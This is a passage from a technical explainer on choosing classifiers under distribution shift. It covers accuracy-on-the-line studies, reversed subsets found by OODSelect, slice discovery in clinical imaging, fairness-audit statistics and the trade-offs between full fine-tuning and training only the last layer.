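On CIFAR-10.2, changing a model's settings, training it for less time or giving it fewer examples moved it along the same line relating in-domain accuracy to accuracy on the new data. A developer with candidates like these could choose the one with the highest in-domain accuracy and lose almost no accuracy on the new data.

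The pattern did not hold under other shifts. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, R² fell to 0.44. On an older version of the wildlife dataset, pretrained models fell along a nearly vertical line. Its in-domain test contained photographs from the same bursts as the training photographs, which probably made the test so easy that good and bad models scored about the same. A developer who sees a vertical line should therefore check the in-domain test for near-duplicates of training examples before attributing the line to underspecification.

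If in-domain and shifted accuracy fall on a rising line for the expected shifts, they advise choosing the model that performs best in-domain. They add that if a line holds for one shift, it is reasonable to expect one for similar shifts. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) illustrates why that similarity matters. Among models trained on CIFAR-10, in-domain accuracy was the best predictor of performance on corrupted images, but a weak and inconsistent predictor when the classes changed.

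### Why better models usually stay better

Miller and colleagues explain the straight line with a simple mathematical model. Each input is a list of d numbers, and the inputs of the two classes form round clouds centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ is right with probability Φ(m), where

m = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

The probit of its accuracy is therefore simply m, the distance of each centre from the classifier's boundary in units of the clouds' spread. Now let a shift multiply μ by α, move it a distance β in a random direction, and multiply σ by γ. The probit of the new accuracy is

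(α/γ)·m + (β/(γσ))·cos(angle between θ and the random direction).

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The second differs between classifiers, but in a space with many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, so the cosine is close to zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier is no further from the line than

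(β/(γσ))·√(2 log(2/δ)/d).

One of the simulations uses α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and d = 100,000. With these values, and assuming σ = 1, the limit is 0.004 at 95% probability, so a classifier that is 95% accurate in-domain would be almost exactly 87.5% accurate after the shift. With only 100 dimensions, the limit is 0.14, and the new accuracy could be anywhere from 84.5% to 90.1%.

The argument holds only if the shift's direction is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. This is false when a shortcut fails, because the shift then changes a feature that the classifier weighted heavily. The clouds must also keep their shape. Miller and colleagues tested this second condition on the noisy CIFAR-10 images. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

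Mania and Sra's explanation does not depend on the shape of the data. Suppose classifier B leads classifier A by four points because B alone is right on 6% of cases and A alone is right on 2%. A can overtake B only if the cases that A alone gets right become more common than those that B alone gets right. Mania and Sra give two conditions that together keep accuracies close to a line:

- A less accurate model is rarely right where a more accurate one is wrong. Among the 66 ImageNet models, this happened on less than 9% of images for every pair, and on less than 5% for 76% of pairs.
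- The shift does not greatly change how common each pattern of right and wrong answers is. For any three models, they consider the six patterns in which some are right and some wrong. If a pattern has probability p on the old data, its probability on the new ImageNet test set was between 0.69p − 0.005 and 1.38p + 0.008.

Neither condition is enough alone. In one example, three models are right on 60%, 70% and 80% of cases, and the better models get right every case that a worse one does. After a large shift they score 50%, 90% and 90%, and these scores plotted against the original ones are far from a line. In another example, the shift is no larger than the one between the two ImageNet test sets, but the models make their errors independently. Their scores change from 60%, 70% and 80% to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, so the middle model drops to last.

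Li's shortcut example meets the first condition about as well as the ImageNet models do. In training, only the stable rule was right on 7.75% of cases. The second condition allows this share to rise to about 11.5% after the shift. But when the shortcut's correlation with the label changes to −0.30, the share rises to about 50% and the ranking reverses. The two conditions therefore describe a harmless shift, and a developer cannot check the second without labelled data from the new domain. Mania and Sra leave open when their conditions hold and why models make such similar errors.

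### No falling lines in 172 comparisons

Wenzel and colleagues looked for these patterns on a much wider range of data. They grouped 36 image datasets into ten tasks with shared labels and formed 172 pairs of one training domain and one new domain. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks from nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet, varying the amount of data, the training settings and the way they altered the training images.

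Only some of the pairs showed a clear rising line, which contradicts the idea that accuracy on the line is the normal case. On pairs with a vertical line, the models' ranking on the new data seemed largely random from one pair to the next. But Wenzel and colleagues never saw a falling line. Error rate on the training domain predicted error on new data better than any other measure they computed there, including resistance to deliberately altered images and the reliability of the model's probabilities. They conclude that maximising in-domain accuracy is still a good strategy.

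The nine architectures ranked in almost the same order by average in-domain error and average out-of-domain error. DeiT had the lowest of both, at 10.1% and 36.4%, and DenseNet169 had the highest, at 14.5% and 44.3%. These averages cover many datasets, so they do not show that the same architecture is best for any particular new hospital.

When a task had several new domains, a model's error on the others predicted its error on the one of interest better than any other measure, including in-domain error. This supports testing on a held-out source even where models with lower in-domain error also tend to have lower error on new data.

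### Falling lines on tissue images

Camelyon17, the collection of tissue slides from different hospitals, was already an exception in Miller and colleagues' experiments. The task is to decide whether a small image contains tumour tissue. The R² between in-domain accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital was only 0.40. Models with 95% in-domain accuracy scored between about 50% (chance level) and 95% at the new hospital.

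Teney and colleagues suspected that some of this scatter hid cases where performance on new data falls as performance on old data rises. They started from ten DenseNets (a type of image network) that the dataset's creators had pretrained with different seeds. For each network, they retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's features into an answer, using ten new seeds. Saving a version after each of ten epochs, or passes through the training data, gave 1,000 classifiers.

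They also wanted classifiers that ordinary training would seldom produce. For these, they trained 24 copies of the last layer at the same time and minimised

classification loss + 10 × diversity loss.

The diversity loss compares the copies' gradients, which measure how strongly each feature affects a copy's output. It sums the dot products of the gradients for each pair of copies on each training image. This product is large when both copies respond to the same features in the same way, so minimising it pushes the copies to use different features. Repeating the training for every seed and training length gave another 24,000 classifiers.

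Teney and colleagues plotted the results for each pretrained network separately. Among the ordinarily trained classifiers, changing the seed made little difference, but training for more epochs tended to raise in-domain accuracy and lower accuracy at the new hospital. The in-domain differences were small, and in some plots the pattern was visible only when enlarged. The diverse classifiers covered a wider range, which made the pattern clearer. In several plots, out-of-domain accuracy first rose with in-domain accuracy and then fell, so the most accurate classifier at the new hospital was not the one with the highest in-domain accuracy.

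The falling lines vanished when all ten networks were put on one plot with only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs. This can happen as in the following example, which uses invented numbers. Suppose that between one epoch and ten, two networks both go from 93% to 95% in-domain, while at the new hospital the first falls from 74% to 68% and the second from 62% to 56%. Each network has a falling line. If the plot contains only the ten-epoch versions, both dots sit at 95% in-domain, one at 68% and the other at 56% at the new hospital, forming a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues reported.

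Teney and colleagues then tried five more datasets, using only standard training methods with ten random seeds and scoring the models after every epoch. Higher scores on the old data went with lower scores on the new data to some extent in four of the five.

| Task | Change in the new data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting abstracts of research papers into 172 subjects | A different period | Clear trade-off, between training methods and within each method |
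| Telling two kinds of bird apart (waterbirds) | Artificial reversal of the link between bird and background | Clear trade-off |
| Finding toxic online comments (CivilComments) | Score on the worst group of comments | Pronounced trade-off after fine-tuning the whole network, minimal after training only the last layer |
| Classifying yearbook portraits as male or female | A different period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the best models |
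| Predicting whether patients return to hospital | A different period | Mostly rising, with at most a marginal gain from choosing on new data |

The evidence is less one-sided than "four of five" suggests. Two of the four plots compare average accuracy on the old data with worst-group accuracy on the new data, and these two measures can trade off even if average accuracy on the new data does not fall. The waterbirds reversal is also artificial. The paper abstracts are the clearest other example of a natural shift, and the yearbook trade-off is small. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how often falling lines occur.

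### Testing both sides

Few people would deploy most of the diverse classifiers. Teney and colleagues chose the number of copies and the weight on diversity to get a wide range of in-domain accuracies, which helps map what is possible but produces many poor models. They also trained only the last layers, so the pattern might not appear among full networks trained for diversity.

The objection doesn't refute the result, because the ordinary classifiers also tended to do worse on new data as their in-domain scores rose. Every developer has to choose how long to train, usually by keeping the version with the best in-domain score. On Camelyon17, following that rule would often have meant choosing a version that did worse at the new hospital than an earlier one.

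The trade-off can also change with the training method. Teney and colleagues note that better methods for Camelyon17 use knowledge of the task to beat all their models on both scores. Miller and colleagues tried one such method, varying the colours of the training images to imitate differences between hospitals' stains. It raised average accuracy at the new hospital and increased R² from 0.40 to 0.77, or to 0.95 after averaging ten runs of each model.

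Current models pretrained on pathology images seem to rank in much the same order in and out of domain. *PRISM* (2026) tested eight models on all 20 ordered pairs of Camelyon17's five hospitals and combined in-domain AUROC, out-of-domain AUROC and the drop between them into one index. The ranking on this index had a Kendall correlation of 0.71 with the in-domain ranking and 0.93 with the out-of-domain ranking. With eight models, this means the in-domain and out-of-domain rankings agree on the order of at least 23 of the 28 pairs of models.

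Part of the scatter on Camelyon17 may arise because the test images come from only ten slides at the new hospital, and images cut from the same slide resemble each other. Miller and colleagues imitated this by building test sets of 10,000 images from a few originals, and the line almost disappeared when each class had only one or two originals. Thousands of images from ten slides may therefore be weak evidence of how models would rank on the hospital's other slides.

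Selecting models before comparing them weakens the evidence for rising lines. Wenzel and colleagues first tried many learning rates and training lengths on part of their data, then kept four combinations that included the best performers for each architecture. If the best model for a new domain is one that stopped training early and has a mediocre in-domain score, researchers who discard such models cannot find it. They would also miss it if they trained every model for a fixed, long time.

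But selecting top in-domain models should also make rising lines harder to see, because it narrows the range on the horizontal axis. Where Wenzel and colleagues still found a clear rising line, the model with the best in-domain accuracy was a sound choice among those they tested. Their vertical lines are only weak evidence that no falling line exists. Choosing by in-domain accuracy is therefore a reasonable first guess for a new problem, and a vertical line is a reason to include the models that the usual selection would have discarded.

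### How many candidates a trend needs

With few candidates, a trend can easily arise by chance. Even if the two scores are unrelated, three candidates will rank in the same order on both one time in six. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for an observed correlation of 0.5.

| Independent candidates | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 |
| 30 | 0.17 to 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

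With ten candidates, a developer can detect a very strong trend but cannot distinguish a moderate one from none. For Kutlu and Çolak's nine heart-sound networks, the rank correlation between scores on the training collection and scores on CinC is near zero, but its confidence interval runs from about −0.65 to 0.68. About 30 candidates is a sensible minimum for detecting a moderate trend, and a developer can easily produce that many by varying seeds and settings.

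These figures also apply only if the candidates are independent. Ten epochs of one training run are not independent, and neither are Teney and colleagues' 1,000 ordinary classifiers, which share ten pretrained networks. It is best to join the epochs of each run with a line and check whether most of the lines bend the same way.

Candidates should differ in whatever might change the features they rely on, such as training length, regularisation, alterations to the training images and pretraining data. Different architectures may not be enough, since they can share the same biases, as Teney and colleagues point out. Adding very weak models does not help either. Miller and colleagues note that one can replace more and more of a single classifier's answers with random ones. Plotted on linear axes, the resulting accuracies form a perfect straight line down to the accuracy of guessing. This line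 slopes upward whenever the original classifier beats guessing on both datasets, but it does not show which good classifier to choose.

Plotting different families of models together can also mislead. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) compared ordinary image models with models trained on images and text together. On four new datasets, each family formed its own line, and the image-text models could do better on new data despite lower in-domain accuracy. A single line through both families would have hidden this. *Monotonic Risk Relations under Distribution Shifts* proves that, for certain shifts, each class of training method has its own steady relation between the two scores, which is a theoretical reason to expect separate curves. Giving each family its own colour is enough to make the separate trends visible.

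Even a very strong overall trend may not show which model to choose. On the new ImageNet test set, some models fell up to one point from the best-fitting line, so the line cannot be used to rank two leading models that are half a point apart. A hospital choosing between two finished classifiers has no trend to use, but it can run both on the same new films and count the cases that each gets right and the other gets wrong.

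Suppose A, the in-domain leader, correctly classifies 18 of 500 new films that B gets wrong, while B correctly classifies 30 that A gets wrong. B is then 2.4 percentage points more accurate. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence for rejecting A. With 2,000 films and the same proportions, a split at least as uneven would occur less than 0.1% of the time.

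## Finding failures that the average hides

A classifier can have the best average score on new data and still be the wrong choice for many cases. Suppose 60% of a hospital's new films are of patients who can stand (group A) and 40% are of patients in bed (group B).

| | Group A (60%) | Group B (40%) | All films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 92% | 55% | 77.2% |
| Model 2 | 80% | 65% | 74% |

Model 1 has the higher average because its 12-point lead in the larger group outweighs its 10-point deficit in the smaller one. A hospital that looked only at the last column would choose Model 1 and make one extra error for every ten patients in group B. The ranking also depends on the mix of patients, and Model 2 would have the higher average if group B made up more than about 55% of the films.

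Averaging can hide a falling trend across many models in the same way. Suppose each extra point of in-domain accuracy goes with one more point on group A, which makes up 60% of the patients, and half a point less on group B, which makes up the other 40%. Accuracy on all the films together then rises by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 points. A plot of the average would show "accuracy on the line", with accuracy after the shift rising alongside in-domain accuracy, even though it falls for group B.

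### How OODSelect searches for a reversed subset

In this example, someone has already sorted the films into groups. OODSelect, which Salaudeen and colleagues introduced in their study of aggregation, looks for such a group without any information about the patients. It needs the correct labels for the new data and predictions from many models that share the same training data.

The answers go into a table with one row per model and one column per new example, where 1 means a right answer and 0 a wrong one. Here is an invented table with three models and six films.

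| Model | In-domain accuracy | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 | Film 5 | Film 6 | All six | Films 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 100% |
| Q | 85% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| R | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% | 0% |

Classifiers with higher in-domain accuracy are more accurate on average across the six films, but less accurate on films 5 and 6. OODSelect would search for those two films.

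A *selection vector* s records the choice, with an entry of 1 for each example in the subset and 0 for each one outside it. For a chosen subset size K, the aim is to find the s that makes the correlation between in-domain accuracy and accuracy on the subset as low as possible. Nobody could try every subset of 71,433 X-rays, so the method allows entries between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

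correlation + λ · (K − (s₁ + … + s_d))²,

where d is the number of new examples. The second term is a penalty for selecting more or fewer than K examples, and λ sets its weight. Gradient descent can settle on a good subset that is not the best one, so a more strongly reversed subset may exist.

The search could also pick examples that suit only the models it used. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to choose the examples, 20% to tune the search, and the remaining 20% to calculate the final correlations.

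### How large the reversed subsets are

Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and ran the search for several subset sizes. They treat a correlation between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak. The table shows the largest subset they list with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| New data | Models | Correlation, all data | Subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
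|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 1,800 | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 710 | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 (Camelyon17) | 944 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photographs from another collection (VLCS) | 4,200 | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 (Camelyon17) | 944 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
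| Wildlife at another camera (Terra Incognita) | 2,980 | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 2,804 | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The chest X-ray models were trained on four collections to distinguish X-rays with any abnormal finding from those with none. Across all the X-rays, the correlation is 0.86. For a subset of 55,000, the paper's plot gives −0.60, while its full list of results gives −0.46 for a subset of the same size. The reversal is much stronger in smaller subsets. On 40,000 X-rays, or 56% of the total, the correlation is −0.97 and the rank correlation is −0.98.

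On a selected 1,000 of the wildlife photographs (about 16%), the correlation is −0.77. These include bobcats partly out of view or photographed in infrared, while the rest tend to show the animal in the centre of the picture in daylight.

For the X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues could compare the subset with patient records. They report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions (disorders of the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest, which contains the heart). One label for pleural conditions applied to 68% of the subset, compared with 61% of all the X-rays. The subset also differed significantly in its mix of patients by sex and race and in the proportion with support devices. These differences help describe the subset, but a seven-point difference in one condition is too small to define it.

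### Checking for other explanations

Three comparisons make it less likely that the method itself caused the reversal. In one, random subsets kept the usual rising trend, with a correlation of 0.84 for 40,000 X-rays, so a smaller test set does not reverse the trend by itself.

Salaudeen and colleagues also measured the correlation on the examples that the most models got wrong. On the 7,500 hardest X-rays it was −0.44, compared with −0.98 on the 7,500 that OODSelect chose, so difficulty explains at most part of the reversal. The result is less clear for the tissue images from hospital 5, where the rank correlation was −0.74 on the 2,500 hardest images and 0.26 on the 2,500 that OODSelect chose.

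In the third comparison, the researchers used some families of networks to choose the examples and other families to test the result. This weakened the reversal on the X-rays but did not remove it.

Wrong labels could also reverse the ranking, even without a spurious feature. On mislabelled films in a two-class task, a model that identifies the true condition 90% of the time would match only 10% of the labels, while one that identifies it 70% of the time would match 30%. Wrong labels could explain a reversal in a small subset, but they could explain one across all 40,000 X-rays only if more than half of the labels were wrong.

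Normal films make up 39% of the 55,000-film subset and 38% of all the X-rays, so the search did not just separate normal films from abnormal ones. It could do that if the models with higher in-domain accuracy also had a lower threshold for calling a film abnormal, because they would then do worse on normal films.

### How much a chosen subset can prove

OODSelect uses the labels to pick examples that make the correlation negative, so finding a small subset like this is weak evidence. On VLCS, it reached a correlation of −0.91 with only ten photographs. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that a subset with a negative correlation need not exist, and that a large one requires many examples on which the better models do relatively badly. The same search over 3,929 PACS sketches supports them, because it found only a small subset with a borderline correlation. The researchers accept that a subset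 that small may be too noisy to be informative.

Testing on separate models shows that the reversal applies to other models of the same kind, but not that it applies to other patients, because the examples are the same ones the search chose. OODSelect also provides no rule for deciding whether a new patient belongs to the subset, so a hospital could not use it to choose between Model 1 and Model 2 for each film.

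Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". These percentages match the smallest and largest subsets in the table, but the researchers defined those subsets by a correlation of −0.3 or lower, which is a much weaker condition than the best model becoming the worst.

If the two accuracies follow a joint normal distribution and two models are picked at random, the model with the higher in-domain accuracy does worse on the subset about 60% of the time at a correlation of −0.3, about 70% at −0.60, and about 92% at −0.97. If the accuracies were unrelated, this would happen 50% of the time. Ghassemi's statement is therefore close to the truth for 56% of the X-rays, where the order is almost fully reversed. It does not fit the 6% of PACS sketches, where the rank correlation is positive.

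A correlation also ignores the size of the differences. If three models score 81%, 80.5% and 80% on a subset, their scores can have a correlation of −1 with in-domain accuracy, but choosing the wrong model loses at most one percentage point. The published abstract by Salaudeen and colleagues is worded more cautiously than the press statement. In it, the usual rising trend "can be" an artefact of averaging, while another version of the abstract has "is often".

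The result also depends on how the models were trained. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, without training them on these tasks. On the subsets that had reversed the trend for the other models, the correlations were positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on the tissue images. The researchers warn against taking this as evidence of robustness, because the vision-language models may have seen both domains during training, or neither, so that neither is in-domain. A hospital choosing among such models should not assume that the published subsets contain their weak spots.

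### Comparing a few candidates on known groups

Few developers could use OODSelect on their own data, because the correlations became stable only after about 610 models for the tissue images and 1,010 for VLCS. A developer with two or three candidate models can instead compare them on groups chosen in advance, such as scanner type, ward, age band or the presence of a medical device.

Each comparison should include the number of cases and a measure of uncertainty. For instance, on 200 films from group B, Model 2 alone might be right on 45 and Model 1 alone on 25. Model 2 leads by ten points, and if the two models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. With 40 films and a split of 9 to 5, the lead is still ten points, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 42% of the time.

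A random sample may contain too few cases from a small group. If 5% of films come from the group of interest, 500 random films will include only about 25. Labelling 200 films from that group gives a much better comparison, as long as the developer weights each group by its true share when calculating the overall average. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) shows that in very small groups, accuracy and similar scores move in jumps as cases are added and can be biased.

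A low score in a group may reflect harder cases rather than a fault in the classifier. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance across groups can be an unreliable measure of fairness even when the data represent the relevant populations. Comparing candidate classifiers within the same group avoids part of this problem, since they are all tested on the same cases.

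### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy reduces such a comparison to one number per model. It is 55% for Model 1 and 65% for Model 2, which reverses their ranking by average accuracy. Its main advantage is that average accuracy cannot fall below it if the mix of groups changes but accuracy within each group stays the same. Model 1's average could drop from 77.2% to 55% if every new patient came from group B, while Model 2's could drop only to 65%.

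The floor covers only the groups the developer knows about. *ProME* (2026) notes that calculating worst-group accuracy requires knowing which group each case belongs to. A developer who recorded only age would not notice a failure on one type of scanner unless the errors were concentrated in an age group.

When there are many groups, the lowest score usually understates the classifier's true accuracy on that group, because the scores are noisy. The table shows what to expect from a hypothetical classifier whose true accuracy is 80% in every group.

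| Number of groups | Expected worst score, 50 cases per group | Expected worst score, 500 cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74% | 78% |
| 10 | 71% | 77% |
| 64 | 66% | 76% |

When tested on 64 groups of 50 cases, a classifier with no weak group will appear to have one 14 points below its average by chance. Developers can therefore compare two candidates by their worst group only if they test both on the same groups and cases. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) suggests averaging the three worst groups instead of using only the worst. In its tests with many groups, choosing models by this average almost always gave fairer results.

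### Searching for weak slices automatically

When nobody has recorded the relevant groups, a program can search for *slices*, which are sets of similar cases on which the model does badly. This is called *slice finding* or *slice discovery*. Early methods searched through recorded attributes, according to *BehaviorBox* (2025). Later ones group cases by a neural network's internal representation of them. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes several. GEORGE clusters similar cases within each class, Spotlight looks for dense regions with high loss, and Domino groups cases with similar errors and then retrieves a description in words.

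Unlike OODSelect, these methods need only one model. But the cases they find where that model is weak may be cases where every candidate is weak. The developer still has to run all the candidates on the slice to choose between them.

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) applied a simplified version of Domino to a classifier that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. They first tested the method on X-rays to which they had added two artificial marks, a vertical line and a hospital tag, both more common on X-rays with the disease. The method separated the X-rays by all four combinations of marks. Someone who knew about only one of the marks would have missed the largest differences in accuracy.

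On the real films, the researchers formed 15 groups from validation data, using the classifier's predictions and image features from CLIP, a general vision-language model. They then assigned 22,281 test films to these groups. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 95% across groups based on recorded attributes such as age, sex and other conditions.

Most of that extra range comes from a single group, the one with 61% accuracy, and the search method is partly responsible. The search uses the classifier's predictions, so it can group together films that the classifier called positive. In a group made up only of such films, the classifier is right about every patient with an enlarged heart and wrong about everyone else, so its accuracy equals the share of patients who have the condition. The 61% group is close to this case. The classifier detected 98% of the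 enlarged hearts but cleared only 2% of the other films, and about 61% of the patients had the condition. Without this group, accuracy ranges from 76% to 92%, which is hardly wider than the range for recorded attributes.

A more informative group contained an unusual number of heavy men, and the classifier detected only 10% (±10 points) of the enlarged hearts in it. It detected 48% among all men and 47% among all morbidly obese patients, so checking either attribute alone would not have revealed the problem. Another group, with an accuracy of 76%, contained many films with pacemakers, which the researchers confirmed by looking at the images.

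Some groups had no clear explanation. For example, two groups of X-rays taken from the side differed by six points in accuracy even though their recorded attributes were similar. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical data, the differences in performance were similar, but the groups had different characteristics. A developer should therefore treat the groups as suggestions for further testing, not as a complete list of the classifier's weaknesses.

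Describing a slice in words can introduce another error. In a study with 15 participants, *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) found that people could correctly describe most of the images in a slice and still be wrong about the failure, because the model did well on other images that fit the same description. Different people also drew different conclusions from the same slice. The classifier misses 90% of enlarged hearts in the group with many heavy men, but it may not miss 90% in heavy men generally. Testing that would require a new set of films from heavy men, including those the search had put in other groups.

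### The danger of testing too many groups

Each extra group tested adds another chance of a false alarm. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) examined COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. They combined race, gender and age to form 58 groups. If COMPAS treated all the groups equally and someone tested each one separately at the 5% level, about three would appear to differ by chance. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 95%.

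The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 58 groups, a result would need a p-value below about 0.0009 instead of 0.05. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it can miss real failures in small groups.

Cherian and Candès offer two alternatives for different purposes. To certify that a model is adequate in every group, they calculate error margins that hold for all groups at once. They randomly resample the test data many times with replacement, each time recording the largest deviation in any group after adjusting for group size. They then set the margins using the value that 95% of these largest deviations stay below. This method accounts for overlap between groups, which the Bonferroni correction ignores.

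An audit can flag groups for further investigation, accepting some false alarms but limiting the expected share of flags that are wrong. One audit of COMPAS flagged groups whose rate of false "high-risk" predictions was more than five percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of false alarms to 10%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a common way to set such a limit, and *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses it for the same task. The developer sorts the p-values of the m groups from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with a threshold of k/m times the chosen limit. The developer then flags the group with the largest p-value at or below its threshold, along with every group before it. With five groups and a limit of 10%, the thresholds are 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. If the p-values are 0.4%, 3%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the procedure flags the first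 three groups. A Bonferroni correction at the same limit would flag only the first.

These corrections apply when the developer fixes the list of groups before seeing the results. An automatic search considers far more groups than it reports, so the worst slice it finds will look worse than it is. In the example with 64 equally good groups, a developer who picked the worst one would see an accuracy of about 66%, but it would return to about 80% on new films from the same group. Clinical trial researchers call this the *winner's curse*. The correction in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) removes most of it, but not all.

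The safest check is to search one part of the data for slices where a model fails and score those slices on another part, as Bissoto and colleagues did. If the search suggests that Model 1 fails on films with pacemakers, the developer can run both candidates on every pacemaker film in the second part. If there are too few to tell the candidates apart, the developer should label more pacemaker films rather than another random batch, which would contain few of them.

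## Choosing a model when in-domain accuracy and robustness conflict

One model may perform best on data like its training data, while another performs best on shifted data. The choice between them depends on how likely the shift is and how much harm it would do. Some training methods reduce this conflict, so they are worth trying before accepting lower accuracy on either kind of data.

### How likely the shift has to be

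In the two-feature model, the shortcut rule is right on 90% of cases without a shift and 35% after one, while the stable rule is right on 77.5% either way. If the shift has probability q, the shortcut rule's expected accuracy is 90 − 55q percent, so it is more accurate than the stable rule on average only if q is below 12.5/55, or about 23%.

The same calculation works for any two models. If one leads by G points on the old data and trails by L points on the new data, it has the higher expected accuracy while

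q < G / (G + L).

Here G is 12.5 and L is 42.5. The formula also applies if q is the share of cases that will come from a new population, such as a second clinic, and the hospital then gets the average accuracy. If q is instead the chance that everything changes at once, the hospital gets either 90% or 35%. A hospital that could not tolerate 35% might choose B even when q is only 10%.

An error after the shift may also do more harm than one before it, for instance because the new patients are sicker. If it does c times as much harm, A is better when q/(1−q) is below 0.125/(0.425c).

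| Cost of an error after the shift, relative to one before | A is better while the chance of the shift is below |
|---|---|
| Half | 37% |
| Equal | 23% |
| Twice | 13% |
| Five times | 6% |
| Ten times | 3% |

The limit also depends on the kinds of errors the classifiers make. Suppose missing a patient does four times as much harm as a false alarm, and half of each classifier's errors are normally misses. If misses rise to 70% of A's errors after the shift, the limit drops from 23% to about 18%.

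The developer only needs to estimate q well enough to tell whether it is above or below the limit. If a hospital has replaced its scanners twice in ten years, 20% a year is a reasonable starting point. Many scanner replacements would not make A perform worse than B, though, and the estimate should count only shifts that would.

### Training all layers or only the last

Most developers now start from a pretrained network and adapt it to their task. They can update every layer, or keep the features fixed and train only the last layer. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on six image datasets and ten shifted test sets. Updating every layer gave higher average accuracy on data from the training domain (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower average accuracy on the shifted test sets (59.3%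 against 66.2%).

By the formula above, training only the last layer is better if the chance of the shift exceeds 24%. That average covers very different cases. The table shows accuracy on old and new data for six of them.

| Old data → new data | All layers | Last layer only | Last layer only is better if the chance of the shift exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → a close copy of it (CIFAR-10.1) | 97.3% → 92.3% | 91.8% → 82.7% | Never better |
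| CIFAR-10 → photographs from another collection (STL) | 97.3% → 82.4% | 91.8% → 85.1% | 67% |
| Satellite images of North America → Africa and Europe | 56.5% → 32.0% | 49.1% → 36.6% | 62% |
| Some species of an animal → other species of it (Living-17) | 97.1% → 77.8% | 96.5% → 82.2% | 12% |
| ImageNet photographs → paintings, sculptures and the like | 81.7% → 52.4% | 79.7% → 70.6% | 10% |
| Sketches → photographs, clip art and paintings (DomainNet) | 84.5% → 55.5% | 89.4% → 79.7% | Always better |

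Kumar and colleagues explain the loss on new data with a simple linear model. In an invented example of such a model, the prediction is v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ are pretrained features and v is the last layer. The correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has already set b₁ and b₂ to 1, so the model only needs v = 2. In the training domain, x₂ is always 0.

Training v alone gives v = 2, and the model is then right everywhere. Suppose the developer instead trains v, b₁ and b₂ together, starting from v = 0 and taking very small steps. Both v and b₁ grow until their product is 2, at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. But b₂ stays at 1, because x₂ is 0 in every training example. The model makes no errors in the training domain, yet it predicts 2x₁ + 1.25x₂ in a domain where x₂ varies.

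The damage occurs because v starts far from its correct value. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the last layer first and then the whole network. In the example, v would already be 2 when the second stage began, so no error would be left to distort b₁. On the real datasets, this method's accuracy was 85.7% on the old data and 68.9% on the new data, better than either method alone. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on the old data only for the satellite images, by 56.5% to 51.8%.

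Stopping full fine-tuning early did not solve the problem. Even when the researchers used the new data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy on that data, compared with 67.1% for training only the last layer. The direct evidence of distortion is more mixed. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of old images only about 13% further than those of new images, whereas in the theory's simplest case the features of new images don't move at all. But the two-stage method moved both sets of features nearly 20 times less than full fine-tuning did, as the theory predicts.

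Keeping pretrained features fixed helps only if those features are good. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning was more accurate on Living-17 than keeping the features fixed, both on data from the training domain (96% against 92%) and on shifted data (71% against 66%).

### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

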